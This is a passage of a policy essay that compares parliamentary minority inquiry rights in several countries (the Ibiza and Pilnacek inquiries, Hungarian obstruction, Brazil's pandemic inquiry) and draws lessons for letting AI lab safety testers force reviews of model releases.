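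These delays would make the right worthless in a lab. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra within weeks of rating it as critical for cyberattacks, and even the fastest of the German judgments, the party donations ruling, took longer. A lab's enforcement body would have to decide within a few days. It would also need a rule on whether a release can go ahead during a dispute, because if it can, management has a strong incentive to start a dispute.

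### Finding facts and scoring points

Politicians often dismiss inquiries as theatre. In the April 2023 debate on the Warburg affair, a coalition speaker told the CDU/CSU to stop artificially keeping a finished topic alive. Hauer (2023), speaking next for the CDU/CSU, replied that Chancellor Scholz wanted to close the affair and that parliament's job was to check the government. Both sides had an interest in what they said, since the CDU/CSU hoped to damage Scholz and the coalition hoped to protect him.

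An inquiry can uncover facts even when the parties demanding it want to win an election. The payment company Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion was missing. That autumn the Free Democrats, the Left and the Greens, then all in opposition, together forced an inquiry, since none of them had a quarter of the seats alone. In December Ralf Bose, who headed the agency that supervises auditors, told the committee that he had traded Wirecard shares while his agency was looking into the company's auditor, EY. The economics ministry soon relieved him of his duties. EY's staff refused to testify, citing confidentiality, but the Federal Court of Justice ruled about two months later that they had to.

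The inquiry also involved plenty of political theatre. Scholz, who as finance minister was responsible for the financial regulator, testified five months before the election in which he ran for chancellor, and the parties predictably disagreed about how much he was to blame. But nobody disputed Bose's share trades. He disclosed them because members of parliament could question him in public, which they could do because three parties had wanted to embarrass the government. One successful inquiry doesn't show how often this happens, but it is a reason not to reject a demand just because the people making it have something to gain.

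Inquiries also burden people outside politics. In 2024 a parliamentary committee investigating Germany's exit from nuclear power demanded all staff communications about energy supply, including internal messages, from the environmental group Deutsche Umwelthilfe. The group filed a constitutional complaint, arguing in part that the demand violated the right to control one's personal data. Deutsche Umwelthilfe reports in *BVG nimmt DUH-Verfassungsbeschwerde gegen Beweisbeschluss des Atom-Untersuchungsausschuss an* that the Constitutional Court has accepted the complaint for decision and given the Bundestag and ministries until 3 November 2026 to respond.

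Reviewers at a lab would also want internal messages, since engineers often discuss a doubtful test in a chat long before they mention it in a report. But if a reviewer could read everything, staff might stop writing down their doubts. So the demand should cover only messages that are on the company's own systems and about the disputed tests, and the reviewer should not reveal who expressed doubts in private.

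## Austria: the right adopted in 2015 and used by both sides

Since 2015, any 46 of the 183 members of Austria's National Council, the lower house of parliament, have been able to force an inquiry. Before then, an inquiry required a majority vote, so a government with a loyal majority could block any investigation of itself. The Austrian Parliament's *Investigating Committees* describes the new right as a "powerful instrument of control" for the opposition.

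The reformers took the one-quarter threshold from Germany and added deadlines, a judge who advises the chair and quicker access to a court. These additions let a minority open an inquiry within months even when the majority resisted. They were less useful against a finance minister who withheld files, and they made no provision for the possibility that a governing party might use the right itself.

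### From the demand to the report

A valid demand needs no vote. Parliament's rules committee, where the governing parties normally have a majority, has eight weeks to check whether the demand meets the constitution's conditions. If the committee rejects any part of it, the members who made the demand can go to the Constitutional Court (VfGH), which should rule within four weeks if possible. In a 2025 case, the Court ruled 33 days after the committee's decision. In Germany's Warburg case, the CDU/CSU waited a year and a half without getting a ruling.

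The president of the National Council chairs the inquiry. *Untersuchungsausschuss*, a legal handbook by Eisenberger, Bayer and colleagues, explains that the president must consult a procedural judge on procedure. The judge also drafts the final report, and a separate adviser protects the rights of witnesses. A quarter of the committee's members can demand files and witnesses, but they can't use this power to summon the same person more than twice.

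Other limits stop a minority from investigating without end. An inquiry should normally finish within 14 months. Members who have signed one demand can't sign another until that inquiry is over, so at most three minority inquiries can run at once (four would need 184 members, and the house has 183). At a lab, the same signing rule would stop five testers from demanding a new review every week.

The Austrian rule on subject matter would be harder for a lab to copy. An inquiry must concern a specific event that has already ended, because parliament is supposed to judge the government's past decisions and not interfere with current ones. If a lab applied this rule literally, it would allow a review only after the release. The lab could avoid this by treating the completed safety tests as the event, even though management hasn't yet decided on the release.

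The Austrian rules also show how to handle confidential material without cancelling a hearing. The chair can exclude the public to protect trade secrets or when a witness might otherwise not tell the truth. Ordinary hearings admit journalists but not the general public. The VfGH (2026) struck down the ban on the general public in June, with effect from the end of 2027, after complaints from people whom parliament had turned away from a hearing.

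### The Ibiza inquiry and the missing files

In May 2019, German media published a video secretly filmed on Ibiza. It showed Heinz-Christian Strache, the leader of the far-right Freedom Party (FPÖ), talking to a woman who posed as the niece of a Russian oligarch. They discussed how to get around the law on party funding and gain control of independent media. By the time the video appeared, Strache was vice-chancellor in a coalition with the conservative People's Party (ÖVP) of Chancellor Sebastian Kurz. The coalition collapsed, but Kurz won the next election and formed a government with the Greens in January 2020.

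The Social Democrats (SPÖ) and the liberal party NEOS demanded an inquiry into whether the ÖVP–FPÖ government had been for sale. The new governing majority tried to narrow the inquiry by removing the alleged sale of laws, appointments at state-linked companies, the reform of financial supervision and the work of the police unit investigating the video. In a debate recorded by the Austrian Parliament (2020), an opposition member objected that the inquiry was no longer a minority right if the majority chose what to investigate.

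The Constitutional Court overturned the cuts on 3 March 2020, about six weeks later. It held that the subject of an inquiry is a political choice for members of parliament, and that a minority with enough votes may make it. The deadline worked well here, since the opposition got its full question back near the start of the inquiry.

Getting the evidence took far longer. According to Kontrast, a news site close to the SPÖ, members first requested files from the finance ministry on 22 January 2020. The minister, Gernot Blümel of the ÖVP, paid for legal opinions that he didn't have to hand over everything. Four committee members then went to court to request the complete mailboxes and stored files of three officials in one department, and emails that ministry staff had received from five other people.

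On 3 March 2021 the VfGH (2021) ordered Blümel to deliver the material that the committee didn't already have. He still didn't comply, and on 22 March a quarter of the committee's members asked the Court to have its order enforced. The Court has no officers to collect documents. Under the constitution, the federal president enforces such rulings at the Court's request. The VfGH (2021) explained that the president could enforce this one because it required the minister to hand over material, whereas some of its other rulings on inquiries only establish who is right.

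The Court's request of 5 May reached the president, Alexander Van der Bellen, the next day. A parliamentary motion described the situation as historically unique. Van der Bellen announced that he would order enforcement, and Blümel phoned him and delivered files the same day. One member recalled in a parliamentary debate that boxes of documents had arrived outside parliament.

The ministry had classified the files at the third of four levels of secrecy, according to a Green member in a speech published by the Austrian Parliament. Parliament's rules make any discussion of material at that level secret, so the committee could not question witnesses about it in front of journalists. The member called the escalation incomprehensible, even though the Greens governed with Blümel's party.

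The delivery was also incomplete, but the president's office could not tell. According to a transcript from the Austrian Parliament, its head of legal affairs later testified that his office had never seen what the ministry had and had not delivered. In June, Van der Bellen turned to a criminal court in Vienna. Kontrast reports that this court delivered the remaining files on 9 July 2021. That was 128 days after the Constitutional Court's order and more than 17 months after the first request. The inquiry ended that September.

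The opposition had won every important ruling, but the minister still decided which documents to hand over. Austrian inquiry committees cannot search offices or seize documents, and they cannot ask a court to do it for them. A lab's reviewer would have the same problem if management selected the test logs. Giving the reviewer direct read access to the systems that store the logs would be better, because nobody would have to prove that something was missing. A delay like the 64 days between the Court's order and the first delivery would also outlast most safety reviews.

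### What happened to Kurz

On 10 May 2021 the VfGH (2021) also ordered the chancellor, Kurz, to give the inquiry complete email accounts from his office. False testimony to an Austrian inquiry is a crime, and prosecutors were meanwhile investigating whether Kurz had lied to the committee about his part in choosing the head of a state holding company.

The immediate cause of Kurz's resignation in October 2021 was a criminal investigation into whether the finance ministry had paid for flattering opinion polls and press coverage. He has denied wrongdoing. SGI's *Do legislative committees have the capacity to investigate unconstitutional or illegal activities*, an international comparison of governments, instead attributes the resignation to his alleged false testimony, which was a separate matter. In February 2024 a Vienna court gave him an eight-month suspended sentence for false testimony,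 but an appeal court acquitted him in May 2025.

The inquiry made the chancellor answer detailed questions under a duty to tell the truth, and prosecutors could compare his answers with messages they had seized from other people. It did not remove him from office or prove that he lied. A lab can't create a criminal offence, but it could make lying to a reviewer grounds for dismissal, for executives as well as staff.

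### A governing party investigates its opponents

In late 2023 the ÖVP, which was still governing with the Greens, used the minority right itself. Forty-six of its MPs demanded an inquiry into "red-blue abuse of power", named after the colours of the SPÖ and the FPÖ. The inquiry examined whether SPÖ and FPÖ ministers had misused public money for party purposes, for example on advertising and studies, in ministries they ran between 2007 and 2020.

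The ÖVP was under investigation at the same time. On 24 November 2023, another group of 46 members demanded an inquiry into whether ÖVP ministers had favoured billionaires, as the VfGH (2024) recounts. That inquiry was named after COFAG, the agency that paid pandemic aid to companies. Both inquiries continued into 2024. In April the FPÖ's leader, Herbert Kickl, had to testify about his time as interior minister, less than six months before an election that his party won.

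Although the ÖVP was a governing party, it needed a right designed for the opposition because it held fewer than half the seats and could not set up an inquiry by majority without its coalition partner's votes. Its question was fair, since voters have an interest in how any party spends public money.

The argument from lack of information is much weaker here. Max Weber wanted a right of inquiry for members of parliament who could not see the administration's files, but the ÖVP had been in government for most of the period under investigation and still ran several ministries. It also chose a subject that excluded its own ministers. Members of three opposition parties, apparently in the same inquiry, demanded files on expert opinions involving ÖVP ministers. The dispute went to the VfGH (2024) because the other side denied that these files were relevant to the question under investigation.

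Critics of the ÖVP's inquiry also found a gap in the law. The Constitutional Court can review a demand only if the rules committee has rejected it. When a governing party makes the demand, the coalition has the majority on that committee and can accept it. The SPÖ and the FPÖ therefore could not ask the Court whether the inquiry was lawful.

Prammer (2024), a Green member whose party was in the coalition, told parliament that the reformers had probably not considered that a minority might also belong to the governing majority. An FPÖ member who had helped negotiate the reform agreed. In a speech published by the Austrian Parliament (2025), he called the missing review a weakness and suggested that the parties may have been unable to agree on a broader role for the Court.

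In March 2025 the ÖVP formed a government that included the SPÖ, one of the two parties it had accused of abusing power. This suggests that the ÖVP didn't consider the inquiry's results serious enough to rule out working with the SPÖ. It doesn't prove that the accusations were insincere, because Austrian parties have few possible partners and the ÖVP's talks with the FPÖ had failed.

Something similar could happen at a lab. A chief executive could encourage five loyal members of the safety staff to demand a review of how a troublesome colleague had run earlier tests. If management alone checked whether the demand was valid, the colleague would have no way to object. Anyone whose work a review would examine should be able to ask the enforcement body to decide whether the demand meets the rules, as long as the review continues in the meantime.

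### The demand that joined three subjects

After the 2024 election the FPÖ was the largest party but remained in opposition to a coalition of the ÖVP, SPÖ and NEOS. Its 57 seats were enough to force an inquiry alone. On 21 May 2025 it demanded an inquiry into ÖVP ministers' influence on the authorities. The main subject was the investigation into the death of Christian Pilnacek, a senior justice ministry official who was found dead in October 2023. The demand also covered police action at protests against Covid measures and the state's treatment of citizens who criticised the government.

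*Verlangen auf Einsetzung eines Untersuchungsausschusses* (Hafenecker, 2025), the text of the demand, began with words Pilnacek had reportedly used. Pilnacek is said to have refused a request from Wolfgang Sobotka, an ÖVP politician and then president of the National Council, to interfere with a planned search of the party's headquarters. The alleged request was a serious reason for an inquiry, but it had little to do with the policing of protests.

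The rules committee rejected the whole demand on 10 July. In the debate that followed, an FPÖ speaker disputed the committee's objection that the demand had no clear limits. He said the demand was nine pages long, precise, and restricted to the period from January 2020 to May 2025 (speech published by the Austrian Parliament). Later in the debate, a member of the governing side asked what the Pilnacek case had to do with the Covid measures (Austrian Parliament, 2025).

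On 12 August the VfGH (2025) sided with the committee. It confirmed that the majority may judge only whether an inquiry is constitutional, not whether it is useful. But the constitution requires an inquiry to concern a specific event, and the three subjects had only a loose organisational link. The Court held that adding a suspicion of party-political influence did not turn the general work of several ministries into one event. It also objected to vague terms, such as people "connected with the ÖVP", because they left unclear which files the ministries would have to deliver.

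VOL.AT's *FPÖ Motion for Investigative Committee Rejected by Constitutional Court* reports that the FPÖ's Christian Hafenecker called the court's rejection a "black day for parliamentary control", while the ÖVP replied that inquiries were not a "blue wish concert". The FPÖ then split its demand into two planned inquiries, one on Pilnacek and one on the Covid measures. It presented the Pilnacek demand in September, and that inquiry opened on 22 October 2025.

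The FPÖ got its main subject five months after its first attempt. The ruling was sensible, because a minority that can combine any number of complaints can demand almost any file. But a five-month delay would defeat the purpose of a safety review at a lab. If five testers added a complaint about military contracts to their doubts about a safeguard against biological weapons, the enforcement body should separate the two that same day and let the safety review begin.

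### The Pilnacek inquiry in 2026

The inquiry is still running, and the parties disagree about its worth. In June 2026 the FPÖ summoned two forensic doctors whom the former politician Peter Pilz had consulted for a book about the case, and wanted a rapid expert opinion from them. Lindorfer (2026) reports in *U-Ausschuss* that the ÖVP called this a low point and that NEOS boycotted the questioning. In *Causa Pilnacek*, the newspaper commentator Gebhart (2026) warned that inquiries risked becoming a playground for party politics.

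Boehmer (2026) reports in *Pilnacek-Ausschuss* that Andreas Hanger, the ÖVP's leader on the committee, expected the inquiry to cost almost €3 million without visible results. His party had an obvious interest in this judgement. In September the FPÖ (2026) gave the opposite, equally partisan account, citing testimony by the former justice minister Alma Zadić, a Green, that political interference under her predecessors had been real and not just office gossip.

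In October the chancellor, Christian Stocker of the ÖVP, called his own questioning "political staging", according to Heute's *Eklat im U-Ausschuss* (2026). That month the FPÖ extended the inquiry by three months, although the parties had originally agreed to stop hearing evidence on 3 November. It didn't need a vote, because the members who demanded an inquiry may extend it once on their own. Any further extension requires a majority of the committee, according to APA-OTS's *Pilnacek-Untersuchungsausschuss wird um drei Monate verlängert* (2026).

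The extra time allowed the committee to question Karl Nehammer, who had been chancellor when Pilnacek died. A former newspaper employee had testified to hearing that Nehammer tried to influence reporting on the case. On 26 November Nehammer denied this and said he had considered legal action against the witness but dropped it because the statement was hearsay. Two days earlier, Sobotka had told the committee that Pilnacek repeatedly asked him for help after being suspended, and that he would never have given it, according to trend's *Sobotka im Pilnacek-U-Ausschuss befragt* (2026).

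The committee has further hearings planned for 17 and 18 December, with reserve days in January, according to trend's *Nehammer* (2026). So far it has recorded senior politicians' denials and testimony that contradicts some of them. Letting the minority extend the inquiry once is reasonable, because witnesses could otherwise keep excusing themselves until time ran out. At a lab, however, an extension would also prolong any delay to the release. The five testers should get more time only if management held up the review, for example by making an engineer unavailable.

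### What five inquiries changed

Keppel (2022), in *Political Control and Parliamentary Committees of Inquiry*, studied whether such inquiries have results. He compared the final reports of three Austrian inquiries held after the reform with two from the German Bundestag, and traced which laws and institutions changed afterwards. He classified the effects with a matrix by the political scientist Hans-Joachim Lauth, which divides the quality of a democracy into 15 fields, including control by opposition parties, the media and the courts.

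| Inquiry | Subject | Evidence | Results according to Keppel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypo (Austria) | The state's rescue of a failing bank | 124 witnesses, 16 million pages | More than half of the recommendations implemented, including new rules for auditors |
| Eurofighter (Austria) | The purchase of combat aircraft | 51 witnesses, about 2 million pages | Serious misconduct identified, but no recommendation visibly implemented |
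| BVT (Austria) | A police search of the domestic intelligence service | 88 witnesses, 340,000 pages | Poor planning and data security exposed; influence on a reorganisation of the justice ministry |
| NSA (Germany) | Surveillance by American and German intelligence | Final report | A new law on foreign intelligence and stronger parliamentary oversight |
| NSU (Germany) | The authorities' failures over a neo-Nazi terrorist group | Final report | 47 recommendations, followed by broad reforms |

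Keppel traces the part that Pilnacek, a senior justice ministry official, played in several questionable decisions through the Eurofighter and BVT inquiries, and concludes that this led to Pilnacek's loss of power in 2020. Zadić, who reorganised the ministry as justice minister, had sat on the BVT committee as an opposition member. This is probably Keppel's best evidence that an inquiry can matter after it ends, because a member who learned the facts in opposition later had the authority to act on them.

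Keppel draws four hypotheses from the cases, which he offers as ideas for later research. He expects governments to implement recommendations more often if they are specific, if more parties support them, if the subject crosses national borders, and if the media and civil society take part. Five cases are too few to separate the effects of these factors. For example, the Hypo inquiry's recommendations were more specific than the Eurofighter inquiry's, but European Union rules were already pushing Austria towards several of the same banking reforms, so some of those laws would have come without any inquiry.

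The study has other weaknesses. Keppel works for the administration of the Austrian parliament, and he didn't compare the inquiries with similar scandals that parliament never investigated. He also counts legal change as influence even when the change was bad. Germany's Constitutional Court later found that the intelligence law passed after the NSA inquiry violated fundamental rights.

His most successful case, the NSU inquiry, is also the least typical of a minority right, because all the parties in the Bundestag supported its recommendations. After the BVT inquiry, by contrast, the Austrian opposition proposed reforms and couldn't find a majority for them. A minority can force people to produce facts, but it usually needs support from some of its opponents to change anything. Five testers at a lab would therefore do better to ask for one named test to be repeated than for a safer release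 process in general, because management would find it harder to agree to the specific request and then do nothing.

Opposition parties in Germany also followed up on the NSU recommendations by sending the government written questions, and its answers showed which reforms it had carried out. A lab's rule could give the staff who demanded a review the same right to ask written questions, with a written answer due on each recommendation before the release and again a few months later.

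## Hungary, Slovenia, Lithuania, Portugal and Brazil: the same right with different results

In *Parliamentary inquiries as minority rights* (2024), the legal scholar Zsolt Szabó argues that only Austria has successfully copied Germany's minority inquiry right. He says Hungary, Lithuania, Albania and Kosovo copied the right to open an inquiry but gave the minority few rights once the inquiry was under way and no court to enforce them. The majority could therefore keep an inquiry from achieving anything.

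If he is right, a lab gains little by letting five of its twenty testers start a review while management controls the evidence and settles the disputes. His numbers support this argument much better for some countries than for others. Brazil, which he leaves out, is another useful test because a minority there can open an inquiry and go to court, but the committee's majority decides which evidence to collect.

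### What counts as a successful inquiry

Szabó's 2023 slides, *Prerequisites of a parliamentary inquiry as a minority right*, count successful inquiries separately for those that a minority forced and those that the majority set up. The last two columns of the table come from his 2015 article.

| Country and period | Threshold | Successful minority inquiries | Successful majority inquiries | Can the minority force evidence? | Can it go to court? |
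|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1949–2020 | A quarter | 30 of 38 (79%) | 5 of 9 (56%) | Yes | Yes |
| Portugal, 1993–2019 | A fifth | 11 of 13 (85%) | 25 of 35 (71%) | Since 2007 | No |
| Lithuania, 1998–2020 | A quarter | 16 of 22 (73%) | 47 of 55 (85%) | No | No |
| Hungary, 1994–2022 | A fifth, until 2014 | 6 of 25 (24%) | 5 of 18 (28%) | No | No |
| Slovenia, 1992–2022 | A third | 3 of 22 (14%) | 6 of 13 (46%) | No | No |

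In 2015, Szabó defined a successful inquiry as one whose final report the full parliament adopts. For Germany, he requires only that the committee submitted a report, because the Bundestag doesn't vote on such reports. An inquiry can meet this definition without discovering anything.

The easier test raises Germany's rate, but it doesn't explain the gap with Hungary. Hungarian committees submitted reports in 8 of the 25 minority inquiries, so the German test would raise Hungary's rate only from 24% to 32%.

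The majority's power to decide whether to adopt a report is a bigger problem. ODIHR's *Parliamentary Oversight of the Executive in the OSCE Region* (2025), a study by a European human rights office, describes how party politics leads majorities to support the government instead of examining it. A majority is likely to vote down a report that embarrasses its own ministers, and Szabó would then count the inquiry as a failure even if the report was entirely accurate.

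Some of the figures are also doubtful. Szabó counts 30 successful minority inquiries in Germany, the same number he gave in 2015 for the period up to 2013, when there had been 33 minority inquiries. He seems to have updated the total but not the successes, so the real German rate is probably closer to nine in ten. For Slovenia, the slides give six successes for the majority and three for the minority, but he had already counted six successful minority inquiries out of 19 by 2014, and a longer period can't contain fewer. The slides give the same two numbers for Austria, which suggests a copying error, so the older Slovenian figure of about a third is safer.

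The table leaves out Austria because Szabó's dates for it can't be right. Szabó lists ten majority inquiries and three minority ones for 2015 to 2019, but the Austrian parliament held only four inquiries in those years, and minorities demanded all of them. The ten majority inquiries must come from before the reform, when a minority couldn't force one.

### How Hungarian majorities stopped inquiries

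Hungary's first parliament after communism, which sat from 1990 to 1994, received 24 requests for inquiries and approved one. The opposition had wanted that inquiry to examine media privatisation in general, but by the time it began, it covered only seven local newspapers owned by the German publisher Axel Springer. The committee wrote a report, but parliament never adopted it.

In 1994 the parties that had been in opposition won 72% of the seats. Remembering their own bad experience, they gave a fifth of the members a binding right to an inquiry and prevented the majority from rewriting its subject. In 1995 parliament's rules committee went further and decided that when a minority demanded an inquiry, members could only vote yes.

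But each inquiry needed a second vote to elect the committee's members, and nobody was required to vote yes in that vote. Between 1998 and 2002, parliament approved two inquiries that the opposition had demanded but elected members for neither. Between 2006 and 2010, it approved six and elected members for one. The opposition could not appeal to a court. The majority could also delay a demand before the first vote, because the constitutional affairs committee had to prepare each demand for debate and had no deadline.

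Szabó counted how many requests reached each stage between 1990 and 2014.

| Stage | Requested by the opposition | Requested by the governing side |
|---|---|---|
| Request submitted | 97 | 39 |
| Inquiry approved | 25 | 18 |
| Members elected | 17 | 14 |
| Report submitted | 8 | 7 |
| Report adopted | 6 | 6 |

Some of the 97 requests date from before 1994, and others may have lacked the necessary signatures, so the first drop overstates the obstruction. The second drop is harder to excuse, because Parliament had approved eight opposition inquiries that never got a committee.

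Committees that did get members couldn't compel witnesses to testify, and they often couldn't agree on a report because government and opposition held equal numbers of seats. One committee in the 2002–2006 parliament got around this by letting each side write its own assessment in the same document, so that both could vote for it.

The government's inquiries had the same problems. Between 1994 and 2010 parliament approved 13 of them and adopted one report. The minority's lack of rights alone doesn't explain why the majority's own inquiries did so poorly. In Hungary, it seems to matter at least as much that nobody could make witnesses talk.

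France had a similar experience in the 1960s, when its inquiry committees had no binding powers. According to the French Senate's *Parliamentary committees of inquiry in practice* (2025), a Senate committee investigating the state broadcaster in 1967 could not hear a series of the broadcaster's directors. The director general threatened to punish employees who answered the committee's questions. A 1977 law required witnesses to appear and testify under oath. A lab's chief executive could make the same threat far more quietly, so the rule should require engineers to answer the reviewer and treat any instruction to stay silent as a breach.

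In 2012, when Viktor Orbán's party Fidesz controlled parliament, Hungary restricted inquiries to matters that questions to ministers couldn't clear up. A committee with a government majority decided whether a request met this condition. Nobody can prove in advance that a minister's answer will be inadequate, so the committee could reject almost any request. In 2014 parliament abolished the binding right. Szabó doubted that the public would miss it, since inquiries had seldom uncovered anything important.

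### Hungary's new inquiries in 2026

Fidesz is now in opposition itself. After Péter Magyar's Tisza party took power in 2026, parliament set up five inquiries, most of them into events under Fidesz governments. In June it voted 142 to one, with 43 abstentions, to elect the members of an inquiry into abuses at the central bank, according to Népszava's *Felálltak a vizsgálóbizottságok, Tuzson Bence alelnökként tárhatja fel az MNB-ügyeket* (2026). Tisza and the opposition have three seats each on this inquiry, and Bence Tuzson, who was justice minister under Fidesz, is one of its deputy chairs.

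Earlier committees also gave the two sides equal numbers of seats, and Tisza requested this inquiry itself, so it doesn't show what a minority could force. The opposition got its best position, the chair of the inquiry into abuses by bailiffs, as a favour from Magyar. *Toroczkai László lett a végrehajtói visszaéléseket vizsgáló bizottság elnöke* (Bódog, 2026) reports that Tisza had planned to chair that inquiry as well, but Magyar changed his mind and gave the post to László Toroczkai, who leads the far-right party Mi Hazánk.

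In July, Fidesz's deputy chair on the child-protection inquiry objected that the committee had passed judgement on the previous 16 years in its draft rules, before it had examined anything. A member of the governing Tisza party replied that parliament had set up the committee because it recognised that the problems were systemic, as Népszava's *Elfogadta ügyrendjét a gyermekvédelmi rendszer válságát feltáró vizsgálóbizottság* (2026) reports. The objection was fair even if the system is as bad as Tisza believes. Testers who demand a review should likewise have to ask whether a safeguard fails, rather than have the reviewer assume from the start that it does.

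Parliament may also be addressing the lack of sanctions. Sereg (2026), in *Milliós bírság, rendőri elővezetés*, describes it taking on a court-like role, with the power to impose fines of millions of forints and have the police bring people in. If these powers cover witnesses who ignore an inquiry, they give committees the sanctions that earlier ones lacked.

The inquiries were due to report by 31 December 2026. *Négy vizsgálóbizottság jelentéstételi határidejét hosszabbítaná meg a Tisza* (Ancsy, 2026) reports that in late October Tisza members proposed giving four of them until 15 June 2027 because of the volume of files and testimony. The proposal leaves out the bailiff inquiry, which Toroczkai chairs. The majority can decide which inquiries get more time, though the bailiff inquiry may simply need less.

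### Slovenia: a protected question and few adopted reports

Slovenia protects the opening of an inquiry better than Hungary ever did. When a third of the members of the lower house demand one, the house must approve it and can't add to the question or end the inquiry early without their consent. Even so, parliament adopted none of the reports from the first four minority inquiries, while both majority inquiries of that term succeeded. By 2014, 6 of 19 minority inquiries and 5 of 6 majority inquiries had succeeded.

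Szabó's argument predicts this pattern. The minority could protect its question, but the majority still controlled most of the decisions about evidence and the vote on the report. We can't tell from the numbers how much each kind of control contributed, because a minority might have uncovered plenty of evidence and then lost the final vote.

SGI's *Effective Legislative Investigations* counts 38 Slovenian inquiries from 1992 to early 2024, with 12 adopted reports. It concludes that the inquiries rarely have important consequences for the government, and that politicians misuse many of them to campaign or discredit opponents.

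Slovenia's upper house, the National Council, can also force the lower house to open an inquiry. In 2019 it demanded one into how police, prosecutors and judges had handled criminal cases against Franc Kangler, a former mayor of Maribor who was himself a member of the Council. The inquiry would have let politicians question the judges and prosecutors who had handled a fellow politician's cases.

The judiciary and the prosecutors went to the Constitutional Court, which suspended the parts of the inquiry that concerned them and in 2021 ruled in their favour. Kangler may have had grounds for complaint, since courts had thrown out several of the cases against him. But he could have pursued his complaints through appeals, and a person with so much at stake shouldn't help to launch the investigation.

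The right had no rule about conflicts of interest, and a lab could easily forget to include one. A tester might demand a review of a colleague who has criticised their work. That tester could still give evidence, but their signature shouldn't count towards the threshold.

### Portugal and Lithuania do better than the argument predicts

Portugal's minority inquiries succeed more often than its majority inquiries and, by Szabó's figures, slightly more often than Germany's. Most of the successes came before a 2007 reform let a minority obtain evidence without a majority decision, so the record supports Szabó less than it first seems to. His 2015 figures imply that eight of the nine minority inquiries before the reform reached a result, compared with one of the two between the reform and 2014. Both of the minority inquiries added since then also succeeded.

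Evidence rights therefore can't explain most of Portugal's record. Neither can access to a court, because if the president of parliament rejects a demand as defective, the minority can appeal only to the full house, where the majority decides. Szabó suggests another reason: members largely respect the minority's rights within the committees and debate the evidence thoroughly. He also writes that some early demands never led to a committee. He doesn't count those as failures, so his rate for the years before 2007 overstates the minority's chances.

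An adopted report may also be worth very little. In 2023 a Portuguese inquiry examined the government's control of TAP, the state-owned airline, after public anger over a €500,000 severance payment to one of its directors. The Socialists, who had an absolute majority, passed the final report alone, so the inquiry succeeded by Szabó's definition. According to SGI, the opposition called the report incomplete and an attempt to shield the government.

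Lithuania fits the argument worst. Its minorities had neither strong evidence rights nor a court to turn to, yet parliament adopted the reports of 16 of their 22 inquiries. Ten of those successes came between 2001 and 2008, but all four minority inquiries after 2014 succeeded too.

At least two explanations could reconcile this with Szabó's view. Lithuanian minorities may have chosen subjects that the majority didn't mind, since a report needs the majority's votes. Members of governing parties can also sign a minority demand, so "minority" doesn't always mean "opposition". Szabó doesn't describe the individual inquiries, so his figures can't show whether either is true.

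The majority could also still block an inquiry it disliked. In November 2022 the Lithuanian opposition tried to open one into the interior minister, Agnė Bilotaitė. SGI reports that the coalition voted against it and some opposition members abstained. Perhaps the opposition never gathered signatures from a quarter of the members, or perhaps the majority could outvote them regardless. Either way, the attempt wouldn't appear among the failures Szabó counts, because no inquiry opened. SGI concludes overall that Lithuanian investigations mostly serve to attract media attention and rarely lead to resignations or substantive policy changes.

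So Lithuania is weak evidence against Szabó's argument and stronger evidence against his way of measuring success. A lab could reach the same 73% if its reviewers asked only harmless questions and management accepted nearly every report. The lab would learn more by recording whether a review found something the original tests had missed, and whether anyone changed the release because of it.

Szabó's figures are more reassuring about another worry, that a minority would constantly demand inquiries. In all five countries the number of inquiries rose soon after the right came into force, then fell and settled at a lower level. Part of this decline may reflect discouragement, since Slovenia's early failures contributed to the lower numbers that followed. But German minorities kept their strong rights and still used them sparingly, forcing seven inquiries in the first Bundestag and never more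 than four in any later one up to 2013.

### Portugal's government fell before an inquiry could start

In March 2025 Portugal's Socialists, now in opposition, demanded an inquiry into a consulting firm owned by the family of the prime minister, Luís Montenegro. They held 78 of the 230 seats and needed only 46 to force an inquiry, so the majority couldn't refuse. Montenegro then called a vote of confidence in his government. During the debate his side offered to drop the vote if the Socialists accepted a shorter inquiry, but they couldn't agree. He lost the vote, the president dissolved parliament and the demand lapsed. Montenegro's alliance won the election in May with more seats than before.

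One can defend this outcome because the voters knew about the allegations and chose him anyway, but they decided without the files that an inquiry could have obtained. Lab employees have no election to turn to if the body that demanded a review disappears. A demand from OpenAI's former Preparedness team could easily have ended when the team did. Once enough people have signed, the review should continue even if management dissolves their team or moves them to other jobs.

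### Brazil's Supreme Court opens the pandemic inquiry

Greece shows how long a dispute over a minority's rights can last when no court will settle it. In 1987, the Greek opposition got 125 of 300 members to vote for an inquiry, more than the two fifths mentioned in the constitution, but 156 voted against. Greece has no permanent constitutional court, so the opposition asked nine prominent lawyers for an opinion. Most of them agreed with the opposition, Szabó writes, but the parliamentary majority was free to ignore them. Only a constitutional reform in 2019 made clear that two fifths are enough.

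Brazil's 1988 constitution requires either chamber of Congress to open an inquiry when a third of its members request one, provided the inquiry concerns a specific matter and has a fixed duration. The committee that conducts the inquiry has many of a judge's investigative powers, including access to bank and telephone records.

Brazil's Supreme Court enforced this right when the majority tried the method that had worked in Hungary. In 2004 senators demanded an inquiry into gambling after a video showed a man who later became a presidential aide asking a gambling boss for money. The leaders of the governing parties refused to name their members for the committee. The Court ruled in June 2005 that the president of the Senate had to appoint them himself, and the inquiry began within days, more than a year after the senators had demanded it.

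In early February 2021, 32 of Brazil's 81 senators, five more than the required 27, requested an inquiry into the federal government's handling of the Covid-19 pandemic. President Jair Bolsonaro had played down the disease and promoted drugs that didn't work against it. The Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, didn't act on the request, arguing that an inquiry would be inappropriate while the emergency lasted. Two senators took the matter to the Supreme Court.

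On 8 April Justice Luís Roberto Barroso ordered Pacheco to open the inquiry. He held that if a request meets the constitution's conditions, the president of the Senate has no power to decide whether the time is right. The full Court confirmed the order six days later by ten votes to one. The committee first met on 27 April, almost three months after the request. More than 100,000 Brazilians died of Covid-19 between the request and Barroso's order. An earlier inquiry might have influenced decisions the government was still making, though it might not have prevented those deaths.

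Bolsonaro also tried to widen the inquiry. In a phone call that a senator recorded and published, he urged the senator to extend it to state governors and mayors, so that Bolsonaro wouldn't be its only target. Pacheco combined the request for an inquiry with another one on the federal money that states and cities had received. This did little to divert the inquiry, partly because the Supreme Court later prevented the committee from summoning governors.

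### What the pandemic inquiry found and what followed

A Pfizer manager told the committee that the government had left vaccine offers unanswered from August 2020. In June 2021 a health ministry official, Luis Ricardo Miranda, testified that his superiors had pressed him to approve the import of Covaxin, an Indian vaccine, despite irregularities in the paperwork. He and his brother, a member of Congress, had reported this to Bolsonaro in March. Four days after the testimony, the ministry suspended the contract, worth 1.6 billion reais (about $320 million).

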